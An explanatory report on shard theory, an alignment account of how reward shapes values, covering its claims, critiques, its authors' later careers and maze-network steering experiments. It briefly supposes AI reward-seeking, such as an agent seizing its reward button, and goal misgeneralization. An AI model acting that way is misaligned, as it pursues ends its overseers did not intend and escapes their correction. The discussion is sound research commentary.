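# Shard theory after its originators moved to other work

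## What does shard theory say about how values form?

Shard theory is an account of how reward produces values in a brain or an artificial network as it learns. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in 2022 with a few collaborators. They wrote for people who work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims fit those of the people they serve, and published on the field's discussion sites, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Its main authors have since moved to other work.

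A shard is a set of learned computations that is active only in some contexts and pushes decisions towards whatever was present when reward followed similar behaviour in the past. A liking for juice would be one shard, and fondness for a friend another. According to the theory, a person's values are the collection of these shards, rather than a single quantity that the person tries to maximise. By contrast, economists and earlier writers on alignment often describe an agent as having a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome (higher for better), and choosing the action with the highest expected number.

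*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of twelve essays begun that July, ranges from the limits of what genes can encode to a training plan for an AI that values diamonds. LessWrong's index page for the topic, also titled *Shard Theory*, dates the central essay, by Pope and Turner, to 4 September 2022. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) had already described shard theory as a research programme that aimed to explain the systematic relationship between a learner's reinforcement schedule (what it gets rewarded for, and when) and the values it learns.

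### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start with how people form values. They assume that most of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its thinking, learns its contents from scratch. On their account, genes set the architecture but leave the wiring within it close to random. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Pope qualified this by saying that genes fix more in advance in some brain regions than in others. He said they fix the heartbeat, probably the flinch from pain, and a tendency of the eyes to follow faces, but not an understanding of language.

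They also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, constantly predicting its own incoming signals and correcting itself when a prediction fails. Language models learn the same way when they predict the next word of a text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. The brain's signals come from the eyes and ears and from inside the body, and Pope thinks the brain predicts them over several timescales at once. This learning produces a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what is likely to happen next.

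The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Simple circuits, hard-wired by the genes, fire in response to things like sugar on the tongue. This is called a reinforcement event, and the brain then strengthens the computations that led to it. The process that selects which computations to strengthen or weaken is called credit assignment. Learned signals can partly replace the hard-wired ones. For example, a dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat comes to find the sound itself rewarding.

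Shard theory still allows genes to shape behaviour. Pope's starting guess is that almost any behavioural trait is half genetic and half environmental. He claims that genes act by tuning the reward circuits and a few other settings, and that the rest is learned. Critics soon asked whether genes acting in so few ways could explain everything that studies of heredity find.

### The baby and the juice pouch

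The standard example is a baby who comes to value juice. The baby doesn't know what juice is at first, but it waves its arms, grasps what touches its palm and puts things in its mouth, and eventually one of those things is a juice pouch. When sugar reaches its tongue, the hard-wired circuit fires. Credit assignment then strengthens the brain activity that came just before, including the activity that registered a pouch in the middle of the visual field and the command that closed the hand. After a few such occasions, the baby has something like a reflex to grab a pouch in front of it, but this doesn't help when the pouch is behind it.

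Meanwhile, the baby's brain has been building a world model through prediction. The baby learns that a pouch still exists when it rolls out of sight, and that it is the same pouch whether seen from above or from the side. Once the brain represents juice as a thing in the world, reinforcement can strengthen behaviour that relies on that representation. Suppose the baby drops the pouch, turns round, finds it and drinks. Credit assignment strengthens the habit of turning towards wherever the world model places juice. The theory counts this habit and the old reflex as parts of one juice-shard, because both grew out of sugar rewards that followed juice and both steer the baby towards juice.

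Later still, the child can plan by using its world model to predict where a course of action leads. The shard now affects which plan wins. Pope and Turner call this bidding, a metaphor for a learned push on the planner. When the child considers going to the kitchen and the world model predicts juice there, the juice-shard activates and does whatever has made juice plans more likely to go ahead in the past, such as bringing a memory of drinking to mind. By default, a shard does no planning of its own. It can only influence the planner in ways that reward has already strengthened, so if thinking of the juice pouch has never helped a juice plan along, there is no reason to expect the shard to prompt that thought. Other shards push at the same time, which is how a baby can dither between an interesting adult and a bottle. The 2022 essays left open what form the bids take, how much weight each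 shard has, and how the pushes combine into one decision.

The juice-shard aims at juice, even though reward built it, because credit assignment strengthened the computations active in the baby's head at each reinforcement event. Those computations represented a pouch, a hand and a place in the room. None represented a reward circuit, so nothing that pursues the firing of that circuit got stronger. If the grown child had to choose between juice that somehow failed to trigger the circuit and a device that triggered it without juice, the juice-shard would push for the juice.

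Shard theory allows for shards that aim at sensations, and people care how things feel. Turner conceded this about food. He thought most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating it than eat it without the pleasure, which is hard to reconcile with a shard that steers only towards having eaten.

Shard theory holds that social values form in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) used the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it (deciding to meet the friend, telling a joke), and with repetition a friendship-shard forms.

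Because shards depend on context, shard theory can explain why people hide biscuits from themselves. An agent with one fixed value for biscuits and another for fitness would have no reason to do this, since it would weigh the two and decide whether to eat. On AXRP, Pope explained the behaviour as a conflict between shards that activate at different times. The shards active while someone thinks about health in the abstract can steer that person away from situations that would activate the biscuit shard.

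### People and trained networks

Shard theory is really two theories, one of human values and one of AI, and either could be wrong without the other being wrong. The theory of human values depends on the three assumptions about the brain. The theory of AI requires only that training builds context-dependent computations into a network, and that those computations steer towards the things that accompanied reward. A geneticist who refuted the account of the baby would not have refuted the theory of AI, because a network starts from random numbers and has no genes.

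Pope had two reasons for tying them together anyway. First, he was struck by how far the methods had converged. A modern language model, like a brain on his account, gets most of its ability from prediction and then a comparatively small amount of steering from reward. Second, nobody can write down what human values are, and he argued that the best way to copy something you can't fully describe is to copy the process that made it. He compared this to reproducing an old painting. A second painter will get some things partly right that a photograph misses altogether, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, even though the photograph captures every pixel.

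The comparison assumes that the second painter works roughly as the first did. Whether this holds for AI is disputed, since developers choose the rewards and a language model has read an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from such a model.

### Reward is not the optimization target

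The theory's most widely circulated claim about AI is the title of Turner (2022), *Reward is not the optimization target*, published on 25 July 2022, before the central essay. Turner meant it in two senses. As a forecast, it means that networks trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake, or at least not primarily. As a conceptual point, it means that reward changes the network rather than measuring how good an outcome is. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He also said that a "reward optimizer" would count against the forecast, meaning an agent that gets plenty of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

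The mechanics are easiest to see with numbers. Take the simplest policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy (the network's mapping from situations to actions) directly after each try. The agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities by the softmax rule, so that each action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. It acts, it receives a reward *R*, and with a step size of 1 the scores change as follows:

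- the action taken: + *R* × (1 − its probability)
- every other action: − *R* × its probability

The agent now has three options. It can take the juice for a reward of 1, look at the wall for no reward, or press a lever for a reward of 100. It happens to take the juice.

| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the juice | 50% | +0.5 | 69.7% |
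| Look at the wall | 40% | −0.4 | 22.7% |
| Press the lever | 10% | −0.1 | 7.6% |

Reward multiplies the change to the policy. If the juice had given a reward of 2, every change in score would have doubled, and the probability of taking juice would have gone to 83.9%. With a reward of 0, no score would have changed. The lever's reward of 100 doesn't enter the calculation because the agent didn't press the lever. Pressing it has become less likely, even though it is the best action available.

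If the agent does press the lever, even once, the picture reverses: the lever's score jumps by 90 and the agent will do practically nothing else from then on. Averaged over everything the agent might try, the updates point towards higher reward, which is why textbooks describe the method as maximisation. But any one agent goes through one history of tries, and Turner's argument is about what that history contains. (Practical algorithms usually compare the reward with an expected level first, so that a disappointing reward weakens the action. The logic is the same.)

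A real network has millions or billions of shared weights rather than a separate score for each action, so an update that makes "take the juice" more likely in one situation also changes what the network does in similar ones, sometimes by creating new computations. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that claim as not generally true and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which the example above uses and in which the training algorithm doesn't search through predicted futures. Both corrections matter for shard theory because the juice example relies on the withdrawn claim.

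Turner gives the example of an AI learning to put away rubbish, with a person pressing a button to reward it. The AI may come to fully understand what the button does, but Turner argued that it still would not want to seize it, because training strengthened its computations about rubbish. An AI steered by those computations, he thought, would foresee that rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into an agent that no longer puts rubbish away.

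Turner argued that selecting for high reward in training doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care above all about their number of descendants. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red thing around, the training data can't distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants to reach goals or one that wants red things.

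Others pointed to theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner thought the theorems' conditions could not be met in practice, because an agent that tried every action would soon die. If the guarantee applied to people, they would eventually travel across the world for the reward from a drug they had never taken.

He accepted that reward can strengthen thoughts such as "this will be rewarding" in an agent that already acts on them, and he expected capable agents to have some weaker, secondary values concerning reward. He also granted that AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent defined as a reward maximiser, would maximise reward, but he didn't think real systems were approaching it. His forecast is therefore an empirical claim about which values form first and which dominate. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence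 on it, not all of which supports it.

### The nine theses

By the end of 2022, the theory was spread over a dozen essays and many comment threads. That December, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the group, summarized it in nine theses, which are useful because they separate what was new from what was already common ground. The table below paraphrases them. Chan commented on how controversial parts of theses 2, 4, 6 and 7 were, and the rest of the sorting is this report's judgement.

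| Thesis | Most machine-learning researchers would accept | Specific to shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards | Trained agents need not behave like tidy utility maximisers | Context-dependent shards are the right unit of analysis |
| 2. Shards steer by concepts in the world model | Capable agents have world models | Most values attach to those concepts, few to sensations or reward |
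| 3. Active shards bid for plans | Reinforcement learning shapes an agent's internals | Shards sway a planner by learned tricks |
| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent pursues | An agent can end up pursuing something other than its reward | The gap is so large that "maximises reward" is the wrong description |
| 5. Agentic shards take control | Agents may become more coherent as training goes on | This happens because goal-directed shards crowd out reflex-like ones |
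| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the architecture | Early experience can matter | Path matters a great deal in nearly all current methods; architecture hardly does |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | Changing the rewards changes the agent | People can work out the mapping and run it backwards to get the values they want |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | The usual division of the alignment problem is untidy | A good enough theory of value formation makes the separate problem disappear |
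| 9. The theory describes human values well | People learn some of their values from reward | Simple inborn rewards plus learning account for most of them |

In thesis 8, goal misgeneralization means that a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Alignment researchers usually split their problem into two parts, writing down an objective worth pursuing and then getting the system to pursue it. Shard theorists expected both parts to fail if handled separately. They hoped instead to use an imperfect reward that would still produce good values, much as sugar and smiles help produce decent people despite being poor summaries of a good life.

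Thesis 5 describes a less dramatic process than its wording suggests. Chan gave a toy version in which each shard outputs a number and the agent more often follows shards with higher numbers. For example, a shard for getting work done can lead someone to avoid video games. The video-game shard then never activates or gets reinforced, so it weakens relative to the work shard.

Chan liked the theory's ambition but doubted much of its content. His most basic complaint was that nobody had a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. He added that the theory did not match his own inner experience. On thesis 4, he thought the argument from selection was stronger than Turner allowed. Many things correlate perfectly with reward when an AI is trained on a single task, but few still do across thousands of tasks, and what remains is increasingly reward itself. This seems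 to me the real disagreement about thesis 4. It depends on how broad training is, which a single-task example like juice or rubbish cannot settle.

He offered a small experiment as evidence against thesis 7. He trained four tiny networks on the same arithmetic task, with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. The networks reached different internal solutions, with three relying on four main frequencies and the other relying on three. Arithmetic is very different from values, but if the starting point alone changes how a network adds, the hope of predicting its values from the reward schedule needs more support than the 2022 essays gave it.

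Thesis 6 fits poorly with what Pope later said. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, he wrote that deep learning is not very delicate or dependent on order, and he cited work in which image classifiers with different architectures learned images in much the same sequence. This supports the thesis's claim about architecture but counts against its claim about paths. Either Chan had stated the thesis more strongly than Pope held it, or Pope had changed his mind.

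### What Pope was willing to predict

Filan asked Pope whether the theory made falsifiable predictions and suggested one for him, that nobody will find anything qualitatively better than deep learning with self-supervised prediction and reinforcement learning. Pope had argued for this earlier in the conversation and did not dispute it. The prediction is bold, but many people who have never heard of shard theory would also make it.

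The other prediction is closer to the theory. Pope expected that no useful machine-learning system would pursue roughly the same thing in every context. He said one could perhaps build such a system, but it would be useless. His example was a language model that was trained too much on a reward for positive sentiment and kept turning every conversation into a wedding party. Filan joked that it takes some flexibility to bring any topic round to weddings. The point is serious, because a system could adapt its methods to every context and still serve a single end. From the outside, its varied behaviour would look much like what shard theory predicts, so testing the prediction would require examining what end the behaviour serves.

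Pope called most of the theory's successes retrodictions, meaning that they fit facts already known. For example, people don't feel anxious around tall sunflowers, and the theory gives no reason why they should, since no inborn reward circuit deals with sunflowers. He also counted as successes the likeness between brains and deep learning and the way a language model's apparent values change with its prompt. On safety, he said shard theory can't rule out evil, because it has to be right about humans and some humans are evil. But he concluded that prediction plus reward is the sort of process that can produce real values, so the current approach to building AI isn't doomed from the start.

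### What would count as a living theory

Others may keep working on a theory after its originators leave, or still use its name after dropping its claims, so it makes sense to look separately at the people, the name and the claims.

Shard theory is an active programme if somebody is now working on its open questions or testing predictions specific to it. A definition precise enough for two researchers to identify the same shards in the same network would count, as would a worked-out rule for how shards' bids combine, or an experiment in which researchers correctly predict a system's values from its reward schedule.

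Shard theory is absorbed vocabulary if researchers write of shards, or of reward as a chisel, in work whose methods and results would be the same without those words. It is a past position if people cite it, perhaps respectfully, as something Turner and Pope held in 2022 but build nothing on it.

Evidence for the middle column of the table does little to decide between these. If a network pursues something other than its reward, that supports a view most of the field already held before shard theory. Evidence for shard theory in particular has to come from the right-hand column.

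## Where are its authors now, and when did they stop developing the theory?

Turner and Pope wrote nearly all of shard theory in 2022 and added little to it after December of that year. Neither took a new job then. Turner says he started at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, in November 2023, and Pope was still a doctoral student at Oregon State in February 2024. Two contributors to the 2022 sequence have also moved to other work. Charles Foster now works on AI policy, and Logan Riggs Smith studies the inner workings of neural networks.

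### Turner's move from theory to experiments

Before working on shard theory, Turner was a doctoral student who looked for ways to penalise an AI for side effects, and then proved theorems about when the best policy for a given reward involves gaining power. He recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he had several summer internships at CHAI and later completed a postdoc there. He dates his work on shard theory from February to December 2022.

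In January 2023 he started examining a small network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. This led him to steering vectors, which researchers add to a running network's internal activations to change its behaviour. He worked on those until November 2024, spending the second half of that time at Google DeepMind. He then spent most of a year on consistency training, which teaches a language model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a remark about which answer an expert would choose.

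Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 because Google had signed a Pentagon contract with no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as Turner explained in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The dispute had nothing to do with shard theory. He wrote then that he was unemployed and had not joined another AI company. In October 2026, MATS's *Team Shard* listed him as an independent researcher who was "working on training invariants into model behavior", which sounds like a continuation of the consistency work. (MATS is a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, and Team Shard is Turner's group there.)

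In October 2024, almost two years after he stopped developing shard theory, Turner wrote that he still thought it broadly correct. He added that he sometimes fantasised about retracting one of his own papers on power-seeking, a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His objection was that it treats reward as the agent's goal, a mistake that *Reward is not the optimization target* describes.

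His regrets were mostly about presentation. He wished he had set out the claims one by one, so that critics could attack them and he could see his own errors sooner. He also wished he had called it the "shard frame", because the word "theory" had confused people. More seriously, he said that he and Pope had never got far into the interesting parts, which he described as still unexplored, because they had underestimated how much work explaining the basics would take. By his account, then, the theory's open questions in late 2024 were about where the 2022 essays had left them.

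### Turner's reasons for stopping

Turner has explained at least twice why he stopped writing about the theory. The earlier explanation is a LessWrong comment from December 2023 or later, since it mentions the site's review of 2022 posts, which opened that month. A critic had said that shard theorists were so keen to refute the picture of a rational utility maximiser that they ignored the better question of how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had written about that question, though only once in any detail. He said he had more to write about the theory but had got stuck and burned out before he could get past the introductory material.

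He said he was frustrated that some people told him everyone already knew what he was saying, or that they had thought of it long before. He felt "gaslit" because they didn't seem to understand it. He also felt that he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. And he no longer thought theoretical progress was so important when he hadn't yet tested some of his basic suspicions, especially that real trained systems develop several goals that switch on in different situations. So he decided to get experimental results.

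In the same thread, the critic wrote that the theory's literal content seemed to restate the default attitude of many machine-learning researchers, who assume that a network is just a set of heuristics. Turner took that attitude to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he had meant heuristics that interlock and build on one another until they produce intelligence, including the capacity to plan. The two views do differ, but the 2022 essays never explained how the heuristics interlock, so a reader could reasonably have missed the difference.

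In October 2024 Turner gave a second explanation, which overlaps with the first. He said that AI was moving fast and he wanted to make a concrete difference, and that he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do. They would then ask how he had done it, and he could tell them about shard theory.

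The two explanations give the experiments different purposes. According to the comment, Turner would use them to find out whether his basic picture was right, whereas Critch's advice assumes it was right and treats the experiments as a way to get people to pay attention to it. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the experiments were meant to lead back to the theory.

Turner wrote both explanations at least a year after the event, so they may be tidier than his thinking was at the time. They also suggest that the move toward experiments began later than it did. In the summer of 2022, before the central essay appeared, Team Shard's core members, Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope, already planned to publish predictions and then test them on agents that play simple video games. Exhaustion later meant that the experiments went ahead without further work on the theory.

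In the same comment, he also said that, judging by the review of 2022, more people had appreciated the shard theory posts than he had realised. One reader in the thread offered to interview him and then try writing the introductory material.

By then Turner, shard theory's most productive writer, had largely soured on LessWrong, where the theory had developed. When he launched his own website, he announced that he didn't want to be on LessWrong any more, and that the site and parts of the community around it fell short of his standards for discourse and truth-seeking. He copied all 120 of his LessWrong posts to the new site and said he didn't plan to allow comments there, although shard theory had developed largely through comment threads. He returned to LessWrong in 2026 to post his account of leaving Google DeepMind.

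### Pope's turn to arguments about doom

Shard theory was never Pope's doctoral subject. When he appeared on AXRP in June 2023, Filan introduced him as a student applying language-processing techniques to biological data, and as "one of the leading researchers behind shard theory". Pope explained and defended the theory at length in that interview, six months after the sequence had ended. His own writing, meanwhile, had moved on. The posts listed under Pope's name on LessWrong after 2022 are these:

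| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* | A reply to the best-known pessimist about AI |
| 11 April 2023 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Whether human evolution tells us how AI will develop |
| 29 April 2023 | *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs* | Oversight of AI systems that help to improve AI systems |
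| 23 July 2023 | *QAPR 5: grokking is maybe not that big a deal?* | Papers on networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data |
| 27 February 2024 | *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* | The argument that dangerous AI is likely because there are more ways for it to go wrong than right |

By April 2025 he had added nothing to the list.

No title mentions shards, but the April 2023 post continues an argument from one of the twelve essays of 2022, that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. The post uses it against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains while its values fail to keep up. Proponents of the scenario point to humans, who went from apes to spacefarers in a short time by evolution's standards. Pope replied that human evolution took this course for specific mechanistic reasons,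 and that the comparison fails unless the same reasons apply to AI research.

In September 2023, that essay won him a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024). The profile, dated 14 February 2024, describes him as a prominent public voice who put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1% and worried more about what people would do with AI, such as using it for more effective censorship. It doesn't mention shard theory. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, said she and Pope belonged to an "Optimist community" that was preparing more posts against the case for pessimism.

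Pope had drawn the same optimism from shard theory. From 2023 he argued for that optimism directly and did not further develop the theory's account of how values form. People can accept his objections to the evolution analogy without believing in shards, so his success in that debate did little for the theory.

Pope's activities since February 2024 are unclear. No current job, later published work or completed doctorate could be confirmed.

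### Foster and Smith

Charles Foster is on the policy staff of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, according to METR's page *Charles Foster* as of August 2026. He works on using such tests to manage risk. Before joining METR, he led a research team at Finetune, which made products for the testing and assessment industry, and contributed in his free time to EleutherAI, a group that builds open-source AI. METR doesn't give the date he joined.

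He writes on LessWrong as cfoster0, and by February 2026 he had published comments there but no posts of his own. Several are about the computing power researchers need to try out new ideas, or about a Californian bill on AI. He contributed to shard theory through other people's essays and discussions, so no series of posts shows when he stopped.

Logan Riggs Smith moved into interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. He says he was "on the first SAE paper in 2023". An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, is a network trained to separate another network's internal activity into features that a person can understand. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, links his name to one paper, from September 2023. By March 2026 he was working on a variant of the transformer, the design behind current language models. He considers the variant easier to interpret and about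 as capable. He does not name an employer.

Smith's current field is closer to shard theory than Foster's. Chan found that the theory lacked a procedure for finding shards, and such a procedure would probably need tools like the ones Smith works on. But Smith's description of his aims is about understanding networks in general and doesn't mention shards.

### Team Shard's later members

The name "Team Shard" stayed in use after the theoretical writing ended, and most of the people who have worked under it joined later. Alex Cloud joined as a trainee in the summer of 2024, about a year and a half after the sequence ended, and became Turner's co-mentor in the following round. He now works on alignment at Anthropic. He did not help write the theory, but his move matters for the group's future because he is its only mentor besides Turner. MATS describes his interest as finding principled ways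 to build safety-relevant structure into models, which doesn't require any view about shards.

Turner and Cloud also list where several former trainees went. Lisa Thiergart, who was in the group in 2023 when it first applied steering vectors to language models, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. She is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on security for AI developers. Other trainees went to Anthropic or to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Turner and Cloud describe none of the listed jobs as work on shard theory. The group has plainly done well at training safety researchers, but it has done much less to bring new theorists to shard theory.

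### Did the new jobs cause the decline?

Turner's theoretical work ended about eleven months before he started his job at Google DeepMind. In between, his main addition to the theory's central texts was a September 2023 note that narrowed *Reward is not the optimization target* to certain training methods. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State both when he wrote about shards and when he moved to other subjects. The dates therefore don't suggest that AI companies hired either of them away from the theory.

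The weaker claim that the jobs kept people from coming back could still be true. A full-time post at a company leaves less time for unpaid theory, and Turner did not return to it at Google DeepMind. But he hadn't returned to it in the months before he went there either. He evidently thought the job left him time to supervise others, since he mentored Team Shard while he was there and in 2024 hoped to supervise someone who would put the theory into mathematical form. MATS still extends that invitation to applicants.

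People also sometimes change subjects because they hope to be hired, so their work changes before their job does. Turner's wish to make a concrete difference would fit this, though he doesn't list looking for a job among his reasons. It doesn't explain why Pope turned to arguing publicly about AI doom.

Changes in AI may have mattered more. Turner wrote in 2024 that shard theory suits agents better than chatbots. He found it easier to reason about the shards in a person or a maze-solving network than about whatever motivates Gemini Pro, one of Google's language models. He still thought the theory was productive for language models, but he found it less obvious what their shards should be. Someone who wanted quick results on the most important systems of 2023 would have had to work that out first or choose a method that didn't require it.

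Turner has had no employer since June 2026, so no job keeps him from working on shard theory. MATS lists his current work as training invariants into models. It is too early to tell whether he will return to the theory, because only four months have passed and he spent some of that time publicising his reasons for resigning.

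## How much of Team Shard's experimental work depends on the theory?

Turner began his experiments with the 2023 study of the mouse-and-cheese network, which is still Team Shard's most direct test of shard theory. The study also led to the group's best-known technique, the steering vector. The group's later methods are less and less related to shards.

### A mouse trained with its cheese in one corner

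Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralization. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined what it had learned to pursue. The network has 3.5 million parameters, takes a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze as input, and has no memory between steps. At each step it assigns a probability to moving in each of four directions and to staying put. The mouse always starts at the bottom left.

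During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the run. After 200 million steps in 100,000 different mazes, the mouse reached the cheese practically every time.

The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top-right corner instead. Occasionally it settled partway up the right-hand side, and the team at first dismissed these runs as exceptions because they had expected to find only a cheese goal and a corner goal. They later decided that the network's goals were more varied than those two.

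To find out what decided between cheese and corner, Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese parts from the route to the corner. They had about 5,200 of these. Predicting "cheese" every time would have been right in 71.4% of cases. A logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, got 82.4% right from three distances:

- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line
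- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the path
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

This removes a little over a third of the errors. The mouse's choice between its two habits therefore depends to a fair degree on the layout of the maze. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen sister networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes.

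The straight-line distance to the cheese matters most for shard theory. An agent that cared only about getting its reward soon would go by the number of steps in the path, since it can't walk through walls. Turner expected that cheese that looked close in the picture would activate the cheese-shard more strongly, however long the path. This test was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project started.

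The first analysis supported his prediction, and Mini and colleagues report that the effect persists after controlling for the number of steps. But the two distances are correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. After a more thorough statistical analysis, the team called the evidence strong for the number of steps and for the cheese's distance from the corner, but weak for the straight-line distance to the cheese. The effect of straight-line distance was the prediction most specific to shard theory.

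### What the researchers changed inside the network

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations (32,768 in all). The team looked through the channels and found eleven in which the positive activations moved when the cheese moved.

They tested this by running the network on one maze while swapping in those channels' values from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, such swaps changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the values came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The channels evidently carry mostly the cheese's location, but also some other information.

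The team could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. When they set one number in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen spot in the maze, the mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. Across all reachable squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the mouse followed the route to the target with an average probability per step (a geometric mean) of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels raised this to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find. Targets far from the usual route to the top right were harder to reach. Turner roughly guessed that, in the largest mazes, redirection would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom-right.

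The most consequential intervention was the "cheese vector". The researchers recorded the activations at one layer with the mouse at its starting square and the cheese present, then subtracted the activations recorded with the cheese removed. If two activations were 1 and 3 with the cheese and 0 and 2 without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of the run. At the starting square, this necessarily gives the same activations as removing the cheese. The activations are different everywhere else, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to have a sensible effect there. Yet over 100 mazes, it cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03.

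But adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. If the vector had controlled how strongly the network was drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more. Peli Grietzer, one of the study's lead researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. This would explain why adding it had almost no effect, since the network could already detect the cheese. It also implied that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese was in about the same place, which is what the team found.

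Turner also made a "top-right vector", which drew the mouse towards the corner when he added it. Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. To the team's surprise, he could use both vectors at once without them interfering with each other.

One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the network's motivation, when it might simply encode the cheese's location. Turner answered that motivation has to be made of parts that aren't themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. The team did find a motivation under that definition, but the definition is easy to satisfy because it also covers any wiring that leads from seeing a thing to approaching it.

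### Several goals or a bundle of heuristics?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals", but they don't use the word "shard" in the main text. Turner was more direct in online discussion, saying that the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them.

Turner's main argument is that the network must have learned several tendencies, at least one of which was inadequate by itself. Going to the top-right corner would not have earned full reward, because a mouse that arrives there still has to find the cheese somewhere among up to 25 squares. This counts against an assumption he presents as common, that training selects a single goal that would have earned full reward and other influences only decide which such goal it is. Another reader replied that he had never seen anyone hold that idea. In terms of the nine theses, Turner's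 argument supports what most machine-learning researchers already accepted, that trained agents need not be tidy maximisers.

A more serious objection dates from the summer of 2022, when Team Shard published a status report on its planned video-game experiments. The report mentioned an OpenAI agent that had learned to craft diamond pickaxes in Minecraft. When someone gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, it still punched trees and made basic tools, as if it valued the process. The team admitted that this proved little, because training had also rewarded the intermediate steps and the agent was not very competent.

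A commenter argued for a more basic objection, that watching an unintelligent agent couldn't tell anyone much about shard theory. If the theory is false, the commenter expected the reason to be that models, as they get smarter, stop pursuing the proxies they learned early on and aim at something else. Machine-learning researchers already expect unintelligent models to follow rough proxies. An agent made of "if a, do b" rules, with little ability to plan, would also keep following those rules when the situation changed.

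The team's answer was to look for detours, on the grounds that an agent must care about two things if it gives up some of one to get the other and its choice shifts as one of them gets closer. The mouse faces this kind of choice at the decision squares in the maze study. But simple rules can produce detours too. If the mouse followed the rule "work your way up and to the right, unless cheese is near in the picture, in which case go to the cheese", it would divide its time between corner and cheese, and the distances would predict which one it chose.

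One result does suggest that the network is doing more than following a fixed script. When the researchers moved the target by editing channel 55, the mouse often found its way there through a maze it had never seen. The network apparently keeps its target somewhat separate from its skill at getting to it. But the study couldn't check whether the mouse would find another route if its usual one failed, which is the ordinary sign of pursuing a goal, because the mazes have no loops and so have only one path between any two squares.

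The mouse is therefore more than a bundle of reflexes, but the experiment does not test most of shard theory. Shards are supposed to bid for plans based on a world model's predictions, and the team did not show that this network predicts anything. The network also has no later stage at which it could outgrow its proxies. A different commenter suggested repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment and learns from imagined outcomes. The commenter expected such agents to behave more like pure reward maximisers. Answering the objection this way would have taken fairly little work, since a similar cheese task and the code were available.

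### Steering language models

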